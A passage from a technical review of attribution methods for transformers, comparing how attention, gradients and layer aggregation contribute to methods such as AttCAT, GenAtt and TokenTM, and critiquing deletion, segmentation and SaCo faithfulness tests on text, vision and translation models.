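With BERT on IMDB, AttCAT's gain over CAT fell from 0.122 in the original experiment to 0.012 in the rerun, while the gain on Amazon hardly changed. Most of the drop on IMDB comes from CAT, whose AOPC rose from 0.406 to 0.632, while AttCAT's rose only from 0.528 to 0.644. The two groups used different samples and possibly different trained copies of BERT, so their AOPC values aren't strictly comparable. But within the rerun, BERT's gain was smaller on IMDB than on AG News, which has much shorter texts, so text length doesn't seem to be the main factor.

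Attention raised AOPC in 18 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset, and the average change over all 25 was an increase of 0.009. For RoBERTa, it lowered AOPC on every dataset. When Han and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens first, attention barely changed RoBERTa's AOPC, by at most 0.004. For BERT, it helped on all five datasets in both removal orders. The two models have nearly the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from how they were trained.

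Adding attention raised Contrast-CAT's AOPC by 0.050 before the deletion filter, averaged over the four sentiment datasets on BERT. This is about twice the gain from CAT to AttCAT. Subtracting a reference therefore seems to make the attention factor more useful, although Han and colleagues tested this on only one model.

Qiang and colleagues also found that AttCAT's rankings for different classes resembled each other less than CAT's did. On MNLI, the correlation between classes was 0.339 for CAT and 0.017 for AttCAT. Attention seems unlikely to be the cause, because its weights are the same for every class, and a shared factor should, if anything, make the maps for two classes more alike. In the rerun, both methods scored below 0.05 on the sentiment datasets with BERT. With Llama-2, AttCAT scored between 0.09 and 0.10 on Amazon, Yelp and SST2, while CAT scored below 0.05.

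Even where attention improves the deletion results, the comparison doesn't show how. Attention weights change the ranking of tokens within a layer, and they can also change how much each layer counts. For example, if the weights measure the attention each token receives and [SEP] receives most of it in one layer, every word has a small weight in that layer, so the layer adds little to the total. Giving every word in a layer that layer's average word weight would keep this effect and remove the reranking, but neither group tried it.

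### Many layers

Combining layers had a much larger effect in the ablation of TokenTM. Using ViT-Base and ImageNet, Wu and colleagues started from attention maps multiplied by their rectified gradients, then added one component at a time.

| Version | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Deletion, lowest first (higher is better) | Deletion, highest first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 52.94 | 33.42 | 44.92 | 31.95 |
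| With aggregation over layers | 76.30 | 58.34 | 55.25 | 16.98 |
| With the length ratio as well | 77.50 | 59.59 | 55.03 | 16.28 |
| With the direction factor as well (TokenTM) | 78.22 | 60.29 | 55.42 | 16.18 |

Aggregation adds 23.4 points of pixel accuracy, and TokenTM's two new terms together add 1.9. The version with aggregation alone is essentially GenAtt, because without the new terms, TokenTM's update for the feed-forward step only doubles the whole map, which leaves the ranking unchanged. So the 23.4 points measure the value of GenAtt's way of combining layers, and the 1.9 points measure what TokenTM adds to GenAtt.

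The 23-point gain probably overstates the benefit of using many layers, because the baseline is weak. Wu and colleagues describe the baseline as applying the formula "to the input tokens", which suggests that they used the first layer. At that depth, [CLS] has collected information from the patches only once. A later layer might have given a much better map. With Transformer Attribution, using only the last layer gave an mIoU within about two points of using all layers.

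Wu and colleagues also ran the complete method on only the first 3, 6 or 9 of ViT-Base's 12 layers.

| Layers used | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Deletion, lowest first | Deletion, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 63.63 | 42.99 | 43.32 | 22.57 |
| First 6 | 68.38 | 48.66 | 48.28 | 20.17 |
| First 9 | 70.46 | 51.11 | 50.42 | 19.24 |
| All 12 | 78.22 | 60.29 | 55.42 | 16.18 |

They conclude that deeper aggregation is crucial for capturing the model's reasoning. But the last three layers added 7.8 points of pixel accuracy, more than the 6.8 points from the six layers before them. Because each version started at the input, the experiment can't separate the benefit of including more layers from that of including the ones closest to the classifier. A run with only the last three layers would help settle this.

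Han and colleagues first ran Contrast-CAT on BERT's penultimate layer alone, then added layers until they had used them all. The average AOPC with all layers was 1.52 times as high as with the penultimate layer alone, but the improvement began to level off at three layers, so a few layers provide most of the benefit, at least for this method.

Using many layers also helps methods that don't multiply by attention. *LeGrad* computes a separate gradient from each layer's tokens, and dropping this step worsened its deletion results on both large vision transformers in its ablation. With the corrected gradient of Mehri and colleagues, summing over layers produced a gain of almost 20 points without attention weights. The benefit of using many layers therefore shouldn't count as evidence for combining attention with gradients.

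### Adding layers or multiplying them

AttCAT adds scores across layers and GenAtt multiplies them, because the two methods' single-layer scores mean different things. Each layer's AttCAT scores already estimate how much the tokens matter to the output, so it is natural to add them.

Each of GenAtt's entries describes a single step from one token to another, so GenAtt needs matrix multiplication to link steps in different layers, though the result may be close to a sum in practice.

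Qiang and colleagues say they show empirically that summing is more effective than rollout. Their evidence is the heat map for "I do not like this movie", where every entry in the rollout row rounds to 0.00. They attribute this to multiplying by the tiny scores of the deepest layers.

This explanation is correct if the scores are multiplied directly. But none of the scores in the heat map is larger than 0.2, so a product of 12 of them would be close to zero even without the deepest layers. Its sign would also be unreliable. "Not" has a negative score in only one layer, but that would be enough to reverse the sign of its product.

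Ordinary rollout avoids the problem by adding the identity matrix before multiplying. The equivalent for token scores is to add 1 to each layer's score, multiply the results, and subtract 1 at the end. With the heat map's rounded values, this gives 0.95 for "not" and −0.33 for "like", and ranks all six words in the same order as the sum. The heat map is therefore a reason not to multiply raw scores, but GenAtt doesn't multiply raw scores. Qiang and colleagues report no deletion test that compares summing with multiplying on the same layer scores, so the evidence for summing comes from one example sentence.

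### Negative values

GenAtt's use of multiplication helps explain why it sets negative entries to zero. A negative entry means that a step counts against the class. If a path has two such steps, with entries of −0.3 and −0.2, their product is +0.06, so the path appears to support the class. Wu and colleagues similarly say that they keep negative values out of TokenTM because these values distort the signs of contributions as the layers are combined. AttCAT can keep negative scores because it adds its layers instead of multiplying them.

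Rectification also makes a class map easier to read, because only regions with some support for the class remain visible, but it removes evidence against the class. If a photograph contains a zebra and an elephant, GenAtt's map for "zebra" can't mark the elephant as counterevidence. It may even give the elephant a positive score, because GenAtt rectifies each head before averaging and so keeps support from one head that another would cancel, as in the earlier example with two heads.

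Cui, Fan and Chen test the alternatives in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*. They keep GenAtt's procedure and change only the gradient that multiplies each attention map $A$:

$$\text{positive: } (\nabla A)^+ \odot A, \qquad \text{full: } \nabla A \odot A, \qquad \text{absolute: } |\nabla A| \odot A.$$

The absolute gradient gave maps that couldn't distinguish classes. In a picture with two animals, it highlighted both, whichever class it was meant to explain. This is unsurprising, since it treats strong evidence against a class the same as strong evidence for it. Cui, Fan and Chen still find it useful for showing which regions the encoder extracts features from, separately from the classifier's decision.

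In images with two classes, the full gradient gave the target object positive scores and the other object negative ones, and the background was less noisy than in GenAtt's maps. In images with only one class, the full gradient failed to cover the object. For a snail, it mainly marked where the head meets the shell. GenAtt's positive gradient covered single objects better, which may be why later methods adopted it.

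Cui, Fan and Chen attribute the failure to what they call attention transfer. They argue that a gradient shows where attention would move to lower the target class's score. If there is a second animal, attention moves towards it. Otherwise, all 1,000 classes rely on the same region, and the other 999 together pull attention in a direction that is hard to interpret. To test this, they lowered the zebra's logit while letting only the attention maps change, and the positive scores moved from the zebra to the elephant.

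That result fits their account of images with two animals, but their account of single objects is less convincing because the gradient comes only from the target class's logit. A simpler explanation may be that positive and negative effects cancel within the object when GenAtt averages over heads, but their experiments don't test this either.

They address this by placing a picture of another animal, such as a zebra, beside the original. The full gradient then covers the target object. However, the model is now classifying a different image, so the map doesn't strictly explain the original prediction.

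Signed maps can also compare two classes directly, using the gradient of the difference between their logits. Cui, Fan and Chen applied a closely related formula to a photograph that ImageNet labels as a kite but the model classified as a bald eagle. The map marked the bird's white head as evidence for "kite", even though a white head is typical of bald eagles. When they looked through the training images for "kite", they found many bald eagles, a problem one could miss by discarding negative scores.

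Most of the evidence in the study is selected pictures, including all the evidence against the absolute gradient and the comparison on single objects. The one quantitative test used 5,000 ImageNet validation images, each with a zebra picture attached. On both ViT-Base and ViT-Large, the full gradient and GenAtt performed about equally when the highest-scoring patches were removed first, but the full gradient was clearly better when the lowest-scoring patches were removed first. It gave the zebra negative scores, so the zebra was removed first and accuracy initially rose. Attaching the zebra created a situation in which negative scores help, so the test doesn't show whether they would help on ordinary photographs. Cui, Fan and Chen consider deletion tests a crude measure and included this one mainly because readers would expect it.

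In *LeGrad*'s ablation, removing the rectification worsened the deletion results on both models. This supports rectification for vision transformers, but the result may not carry over exactly to GenAtt because LeGrad uses gradients without multiplying them by attention.

The evidence from text is less clear. If negative scores correctly identify counterevidence, AttCAT should have an advantage when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first, because removing counterevidence shouldn't lower the predicted probability. A lower AOPC is better in this order. In the rerun by Han and colleagues, AttCAT scored 0.119 on IMDB and 0.126 on AG News, while Transformer Attribution, which sets negative values to zero, scored 0.061 and 0.105. AttCAT was slightly better on Amazon and SST2, and the two tied on Yelp.

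The same experiments appear to test rectification directly, since they include both Grad-SAM and the unrectified product of attention and its gradient. On Amazon, removing the highest-scoring tokens first gave an AOPC of 0.312 for Grad-SAM and 0.054 for the unrectified product. But removing the tokens that the unrectified product ranked *lowest* gave 0.707, higher than the 0.527 from removing AttCAT's top tokens. This happened on all five datasets, so the unrectified product's ranking was very informative but in reverse order.

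A sign error in the code could explain both this and why Grad-SAM did worse than raw attention on all four sentiment datasets. When Barkan and colleagues tested the unrectified product, it did worse than Grad-SAM, but its ranking wasn't reversed. I wouldn't use the rerun to estimate the benefit of rectification.

### How much of the gain belongs to attention

The rerun gives a rough idea of how much attention contributes to AttCAT. Its AOPC scores are averaged over the five datasets, with the highest-scoring tokens removed first.

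| Model | Raw attention | CAT | AttCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.365 | 0.456 | 0.478 |
| DistilBERT | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.513 |
| RoBERTa | 0.259 | 0.378 | 0.371 |
| GPT-2 | 0.233 | 0.228 | 0.233 |
| Llama-2 | 0.162 | 0.339 | 0.348 |

On every model except GPT-2, replacing raw attention with CAT raises AOPC by 0.09 to 0.21. Adding attention weights to CAT then changes AOPC by between −0.007 and +0.022. Most of AttCAT's advantage over raw attention therefore comes from CAT. The table doesn't show how much of that advantage is due to gradients, because raw attention comes from the last layer only, while CAT uses token vectors and gradients from all layers.

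Attention weights account for the smaller gain, from CAT to AttCAT, on BERT and DistilBERT, where adding them helped on every dataset. Even this gain may depend on using the ordinary gradient, since AttCAT's lead over FullGrad+ on vision models disappeared once the gradient was corrected. Nobody has repeated that comparison on the text models in the table.

It is harder to estimate how much of GenAtt's gain comes from attention. Every version in TokenTM's ablation multiplies attention by gradients, so the ablation measures the value of combining layers and of the new terms, but not of the multiplication. Grad-SAM's ablation did remove the attention weights, which made almost no difference on IMDB and a modest one on film-review sentences. But Grad-SAM averages its layers instead of propagating through them, so this result may not apply to GenAtt. The missing experiment would replace every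 attention weight in GenAtt's product with 1 and keep the same gradients, rectification and propagation through the layers. The new entries would need rescaling to match the old ones in average size, because larger entries would also give more weight to paths through several layers.

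## Which models and tasks favour hybrids, and whether the tests can tell

GenAtt's advantage over raw attention varies widely between models. In the deletion tests of Mehri and colleagues, GenAtt with the ordinary gradient scores about six points higher than raw attention on average, but on individual vision models the difference ranges from 13 points higher to 10 points lower. Rankings also change with the images and the test, so a hybrid's success on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

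### Seven vision models

The scores below come from removing the highest-ranked patches first, without any correction to the gradient. Higher scores are better. The letters after the model names stand for small, large and huge.

| Model | Random | Raw attention | FullGrad+ | AttCAT | GenAtt | TokenTM | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 29.5 | 39.1 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 41.8 |
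| EVA2-S | 21.2 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 54.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 63.5 |
| BEiT2-L | 18.3 | 29.5 | 29.0 | 33.9 | 30.8 | 39.6 | 37.7 |
| FlexiViT-L | 19.2 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 49.3 | 21.8 |
| SigLIP-L | 32.8 | – | 43.6 | 45.9 | – | – | 62.2 |
| CLIP-H | 28.0 | 42.5 | 37.6 | 39.0 | 51.0 | 51.9 | 46.7 |
| DeiT3-H | 29.0 | 52.0 | 41.9 | 44.0 | 64.6 | 63.3 | 40.7 |

GenAtt or TokenTM comes first on five of the seven models. GenAtt's best result is on DeiT3-H, where it beats raw attention by 12.6 points and FullGrad+ by 22.7. On EVA2-S it scores below raw attention, and among the uncorrected methods it beats only Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient. The dashes mark methods that need a [CLS] token, which SigLIP-L lacks.

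Correcting the distorted gradient raises GenAtt's score on EVA2-S only from 40.7 to 42.1, so the distortion doesn't explain its failure there. The deletion test doesn't seem to be the cause either, because GenAtt also trails raw attention on EVA2-S in the segmentation test (42.3 against 59.0). In that test, GenAtt is level with raw attention on BEiT2-L and leads by more than 10 points on the other four models it can explain.

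EVA2 and BEiT2 were first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, while the four models that suit GenAtt learned mainly from labels or captions. Perhaps filling in hidden patches produces attention maps whose gradients GenAtt combines badly. Two models are too few to show this, and EVA2-S also differs in its size and self-gated layers.

AttCAT has nearly the opposite pattern. It beats GenAtt by 13.4 points on EVA2-S and 3.1 on BEiT2-L, but loses to it on the other four models, by as much as 20.6 points on DeiT3-H. It is therefore hard to predict which models a method will suit just from knowing that it multiplies attention by gradients.

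Comparing AttCAT with FullGrad+ gives a more consistent result. AttCAT beats FullGrad+ on six of the seven models, by 1.4 to 6.1 points, and trails it by 0.3 points on ViT-L. With the ordinary gradient, weighting token features by attention therefore gives a small benefit on most of these models. But raw attention alone beats AttCAT on CLIP-H and DeiT3-H, so that benefit isn't always enough to justify the method.

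### Photographs and X-rays

Mehri and colleagues also tested a single model, ViT-B, on different kinds of images. They took 1,000 images from each of four datasets, including Oxford-IIIT Pet (photographs of cats and dogs), ImageNet-Hard (difficult images from several variants of ImageNet) and MURA (medical X-rays).

| Dataset | Random | Raw attention | Input-times-gradient | FullGrad+ | AttCAT | GenAtt |
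|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 26.5 | 44.6 | 34.4 | 44.2 | 46.9 | 58.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 13.7 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-Hard | 52.4 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| MURA | 15.1 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 32.8 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

GenAtt is well ahead on ImageNet and the pet images, but AttCAT narrowly leads on ImageNet-Hard and FullGrad+ leads on the MURA X-rays. Raw attention beats input-times-gradient, the simplest gradient method, by 10 points on ImageNet and 17 on the pet images, but falls slightly behind it on ImageNet-Hard and MURA.

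One possible reason is the location of the evidence. In most ImageNet photographs and pet portraits, the evidence is the main object, which attention often highlights without class information. In an X-ray, the decisive evidence may be a thin fracture line in a bone that otherwise looks normal, so a method that broadly favours the bone would waste many of its early removals on normal bone.

That explanation is a guess, but the corrected scores are consistent with it. On ImageNet, the correction leaves GenAtt (61.6) close to FullGrad+ (63.1). On MURA, it raises FullGrad+ to 43.2 and AttCAT to 40.9, while GenAtt stays at 30.1. The X-ray result comes from one model and one dataset, so it may not hold for medical images in general, but it is a reason to test GenAtt before using it on them.

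### Why AttCAT looks so bad in one study

In Wu and colleagues' TokenTM experiments, AttCAT was the worst of nine methods at locating objects. Its pixel accuracy was 43.88, compared with 59.07 for raw attention and 81.79 for TokenTM. In Mehri and colleagues' experiments, AttCAT beat input-times-gradient on all seven models in both deletion and segmentation, and beat raw attention on four of six models in deletion.

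The findings conflict less on similar models. Wu and colleagues ran their segmentation test on DeiT, an earlier relative of DeiT3. On DeiT3-H, Mehri and colleagues also found AttCAT behind raw attention, by 8.0 points in both deletion and segmentation. Six models have a score for raw attention, and AttCAT did clearly better at segmentation on only two of them, ViT-L and BEiT2-L.

The failure on DeiT may have been so large because of how Wu and colleagues turned each heat map into a mask. They treated every pixel above the map's average as part of the object, which can work badly when some scores are negative. Suppose an object covers two of ten patches, with scores of −4 and 1, and the eight background patches score 0. The average is −0.3, so the mask includes all the background and leaves out the object's strongest patch, and only one patch in ten is classified correctly. If the researchers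 had ignored the signs, the scores would have been 4, 1 and 0, the average would have been 0.5, and the mask would have matched the object exactly.

AttCAT's actual pixel accuracy fits that kind of error. It is below 50 percent, so swapping object and background in every mask would have raised it to 56.12, nearly as high as raw attention. But the threshold can't be the whole problem, because AttCAT also had the lowest average precision (48.38, against 76.51 for raw attention), which depends on the order of the pixels and uses no threshold.

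The deletion results on DeiT suggest that the order has a problem with signs. The numbers below are areas under the accuracy curve, which should be high for "lowest first" and low for "highest first".

| Dataset | AttCAT, lowest first | AttCAT, highest first | Raw attention, lowest first | Raw attention, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.78 | 42.66 | 58.46 | 47.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.52 | 22.15 | 37.23 | 28.62 |
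| ImageNet | 32.34 | 31.71 | 48.70 | 25.44 |

AttCAT's two areas are almost equal on every dataset, so removing the pixels it ranks last does about as much damage as removing those it ranks first. A random ranking would also give equal areas, but probably not such low ones. On both CIFAR datasets, removing AttCAT's lowest-ranked pixels hurts accuracy more than removing raw attention's highest-ranked ones. AttCAT seems to find pixels the model needs, but rank some of them first and others last.

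This would happen if important patches received large scores of both signs. Some negative scores might be correct, since a patch can count against the predicted class, but removing those patches should help the prediction. The steep fall in accuracy suggests that many negative scores are wrong. Conservative propagation, which also produces signed scores, shows the same pattern on ImageNet, with areas of 33.24 and 34.35.

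Possible causes include unreliable signs from the ordinary gradient on DeiT and differences between Wu and colleagues' code and the original. They don't say which attention weights they used for each token or whether they changed negative scores. Their results on ViT-B and ViT-L look more normal, with AttCAT's AOPC only 0.01 below raw attention's. Running both groups' code on the same DeiT model, once with signed scores and once with absolute values, would show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the implementation.

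### When attention helps another model translate

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps from a trained translation model (the teacher) help a new model (the student) to translate. This test doesn't involve deleting anything. Maps from attention alone did much better than maps from the gradient methods.

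They used German, French and Arabic sentences with English translations, 220,000 pairs for each language. For each pair, they computed a map with a score for every combination of source and target token. They trained the student from scratch and combined the map with the attention scores in its encoder by adding, multiplying, averaging or replacing. Multiplying usually worked best.

The table gives the results for multiplication with Marian-MT, the smaller of the two teachers. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the target text, and higher is better. The last column uses the teacher's own translation as the target instead of a human one.

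| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic | German, teacher's translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 70.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 67.3 |
| Input-times-gradient, first layer | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 66.5 |

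Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change direction, so it accounts for content that attention weights leave out. It was about as useful as attention with Marian-MT and more useful with the larger teacher, mBART, where it reached 51.4 on German, compared with 39.0 for attention. mBART's attention falls mostly on the last source token, whatever the target word is. Adding mBART's attention map to the student's scores, instead of multiplying, made the student slightly worse on German than using no map. On French and Arabic, adding helped far less than multiplying.

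The gains depend on what the map contains. Random maps lowered BLEU by two to three points in every language, and maps that paired words in order lowered it by three to four.

But the student has information that no translator would have. The map comes from the target translation, and the student still receives it during testing. The map shows which source words go with each word of the answer, which helps explain how it could double the student's score on French. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealized and use the scores only to compare methods.

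A map can help the student and still fail a deletion test. If the teacher can predict a word from its context, deleting the matching source word hardly changes the translation. A map that links the two words would still give the student useful information, but the link would count as a mistake in a deletion test. Deletion tests measure how the teacher's output changes when its input changes, while the translation test leaves the teacher's input unchanged.

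In a follow-up, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to predict each method's maps from the source and target sentences, and checked how often it found the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token. Its success rate correlated with the student's BLEU scores at between 0.88 and 0.97, so the most useful maps were those a transformer could easily learn to reproduce. This gives attention maps an advantage, because transformers already produce them.

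The methods also used different information from the model. The attention maps averaged all layers and heads, while most of the gradient maps came from the first layer and used only the length of each token's gradient vector, which discards the sign. The gradient method that used the last encoder layer did better than the other gradient methods, so the choice of layer may explain part of attention's lead.

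It is also odd that the maps helped mainly in the encoder, where source words attend to one another. A map from source to target fits more naturally in cross-attention, where target words attend to source words, but the maps rarely helped there and often did harm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student departs from the expected translation as it generates text, so the map no longer matches its words.

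They tested no hybrid, although GenAtt works on encoder-decoder models. Their results show that attention contains information about translation that several ordinary gradient maps lack. It is still unknown whether multiplying attention by gradients would keep that information or blur it.

### Damaged images and human outlines

Deletion tests can also be hard to interpret, because models rarely see images with missing patches or sentences with missing words during training. When a model's confidence falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input. Removing patches outright instead of painting them black doesn't solve this, because the image still has gaps.

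A random ranking shows roughly how much damage removal itself does. In the deletion tests of Mehri and colleagues, random rankings score 18.3 on BEiT2-L and 32.8 on SigLIP-L, so the same score can mean different things on different models. AttnLRP's 21.8 on FlexiViT-L is only 2.6 points better than the random ranking. HiResCAM with the ordinary gradient does worse than random on ViT-L, SigLIP-L and DeiT3-H.

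The segmentation test leaves the image intact, but it measures the map's agreement with a person's outline of the object rather than its effect on the prediction. The two can differ, as raw attention on ViT-L shows. Its deletion score of 39.1 is well above the random score of 29.5, so it finds patches that affect the prediction, yet its segmentation score of 40.2 is slightly below the random score of 42.0. Either the model uses patches outside the object or it stores information about the object at background positions, and a person judging the map by eye would reject it in both cases.

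### SaCo

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SaCo, a test that damages less of the image at a time and takes the size of the scores into account. Junyi Wu, who led the study, also led the TokenTM study. SaCo divides the pixels into ten equal groups, from the highest-scoring to the lowest. It replaces one group with the image's average colour, records how far the model's confidence in its prediction drops, and restores that group before replacing the next.

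SaCo then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score also causes a drop at least as large, the difference between the two scores counts in the map's favour. Otherwise it counts against. With $s_i$ for the total score of group $i$ and $d_i$ for the drop it causes, the result is

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

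Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and replacing them lowers confidence by 0.20, 0.02 and 0.05. The first group has the highest score and the largest drop, so its score differences from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. The second group has a higher score than the third but a smaller drop, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. The result is 6 out of a possible 10, or 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores about 0 on average.

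The older tests score random maps less consistently. In one photograph, of a linnet, removing the top 30 percent of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by Transformer Attribution, by raw attention or at random. Confidence could fall little further after that, so all three maps got a high AOPC. Across three image datasets, random maps sometimes scored better than AttCAT and Transformer Attribution on the older tests.

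Integrated Gradients showed a related problem. It did best on three measures that remove the highest-scoring pixels first, and worst on the measure that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. This could happen if removing scattered pixels disrupts the model more than removing the same number in one place, because with a speckled map, removal in either order would then be very disruptive.

Wu and colleagues also used SaCo to find out which ingredients help. They tested four attention-based maps on ImageNet with ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B.

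| Attention map | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.1835 | 0.3783 |
| All layers combined | 0.2453 | 0.4558 |

Adding gradients roughly doubles the score in both rows, and combining layers raises it by a fifth to a third. This comparison starts from the last layer, so its estimate of the gain from combining layers is more believable than the one from TokenTM's ablation.

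All four maps include attention, however, so the experiment shows that gradients improve attention but not whether attention improves gradients. Integrated Gradients (0.1647) and Grad-CAM (0.1142) did poorly on their own, but they are weak baselines for a hybrid because neither combines token features from every layer as FullGrad+ does.

SaCo's results also depend on the number of groups.

| Groups | Raw attention | AttCAT | Transformer Attribution | GenAtt |
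|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3200 | 0.3178 | 0.5680 | 0.6041 |
| 10 | 0.1835 | 0.3629 | 0.3902 | 0.4558 |
| 20 | 0.1411 | 0.3617 | 0.2906 | 0.3651 |

GenAtt comes first each time, but its lead over AttCAT shrinks from 0.29 to less than 0.01. AttCAT scores about the same as raw attention with five groups and more than twice as high with twenty. The definition of faithfulness doesn't specify how many groups to use.

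AttCAT's respectable scores also complicate the explanation of its failure on DeiT. If it had placed equally important patches at both ends of the ranking on DeiT and the two ViT models, its average SaCo score across the three should have been close to zero. Either the problem is specific to DeiT, or the two studies handled AttCAT's scores differently.

SaCo's rankings correlate only weakly with those of the older measures (0.18 to 0.22), while the older measures correlate with one another at 0.48. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SaCo captures something the others miss, but a bad measure would also correlate weakly with them. The better argument for SaCo is that it gives random maps a score near zero, though this is a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee that it ranks informative maps correctly.

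### Keeping the amount of text equal

Text tests can also be unfair by removing more of the input for one method than for another. Huang and Chan found this problem in two existing measures that they adapted for Grad-ELLM. The measures keep or remove each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score. One tests whether the important tokens are enough to preserve the model's output, and the other measures how much the output changes when those tokens are removed.

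A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text, so the output stays close to the original. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scoring kept 80 tokens on average, Grad-ELLM 62, attention 17 and Value Zeroing 8. When tested on how well the kept tokens preserve the output, Grad-ELLM got 0.138, random scoring 0.132, attention 0.052 and Value Zeroing 0.032. These results mostly follow the amount of text kept, and random scoring looks better than nearly every real method.

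Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01. This preserves their order but lowers the expected share of kept tokens from 47 to 33 percent. Huang and Chan adjust the scores in this way for 19 target shares between 5 and 95 percent, draw 15 random versions of the text for each, and use the area under the resulting curve.

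The adjustment fixes the ranking on the first measure, where random scores now come last on average for both models. It works less well on the measure that removes the important tokens, where Grad-ELLM leads. There, random scores still beat attention on average for one model (0.779 against 0.768) and beat input-times-gradient for the other (0.499 against 0.493). On the short film-review sentences of SST2, random scores come first for one model and a close second to Grad-ELLM for the other.

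Equalizing the amount of text removes one clear source of bias, but the results still don't reliably separate good maps from meaningless ones. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when the target is above about one half. They can't tell whether the model needs more context to do the task or whether the methods put their top tokens in the wrong order.

The adjustment also makes the results depend on how the scores are spread. Two methods can rank the tokens identically and still get different results if one gives its top two tokens 0.9 and 0.8 while the other gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Huang and Chan intended this because they want scores that work as probabilities of importance. The adjustment suits Grad-ELLM, which spreads its scores widely, better than methods that only try to find the few most important words.

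They propose two versions of the test that bear on the dispute over corrected gradients. In the version they mainly report, the model recomputes its attention after tokens are removed. The other keeps the original attention weights and changes only the content. In the earlier example of one attention layer, the three tokens are equally important under the second version but not the first.

A method that holds attention constant, such as the corrected gradient of Mehri and colleagues, should have an advantage when the test fixes attention, while a method that follows the query-key route can benefit more when the model can redirect its attention. Both versions of the test are valid because they measure different things, but reporting only one partly determines which kind of explanation scores better.

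### The missing comparison on language models

Mehri and colleagues compare plain attention, hybrids and corrected gradients under the same tests, but only on images. Huang and Chan compare plain attention with a hybrid on language models and leave out corrected gradients. They developed the hybrid themselves, so the test isn't independent. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compare only methods that others developed, but they include neither a hybrid nor a corrected gradient.

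A useful next experiment would compare AttCAT, raw attention and corrected FullGrad+ on the same language model, with random scores as a baseline and both fixed and changing attention. It should also include AttCAT with the corrected gradient, to test whether the attention weights still add anything once the gradient is corrected.
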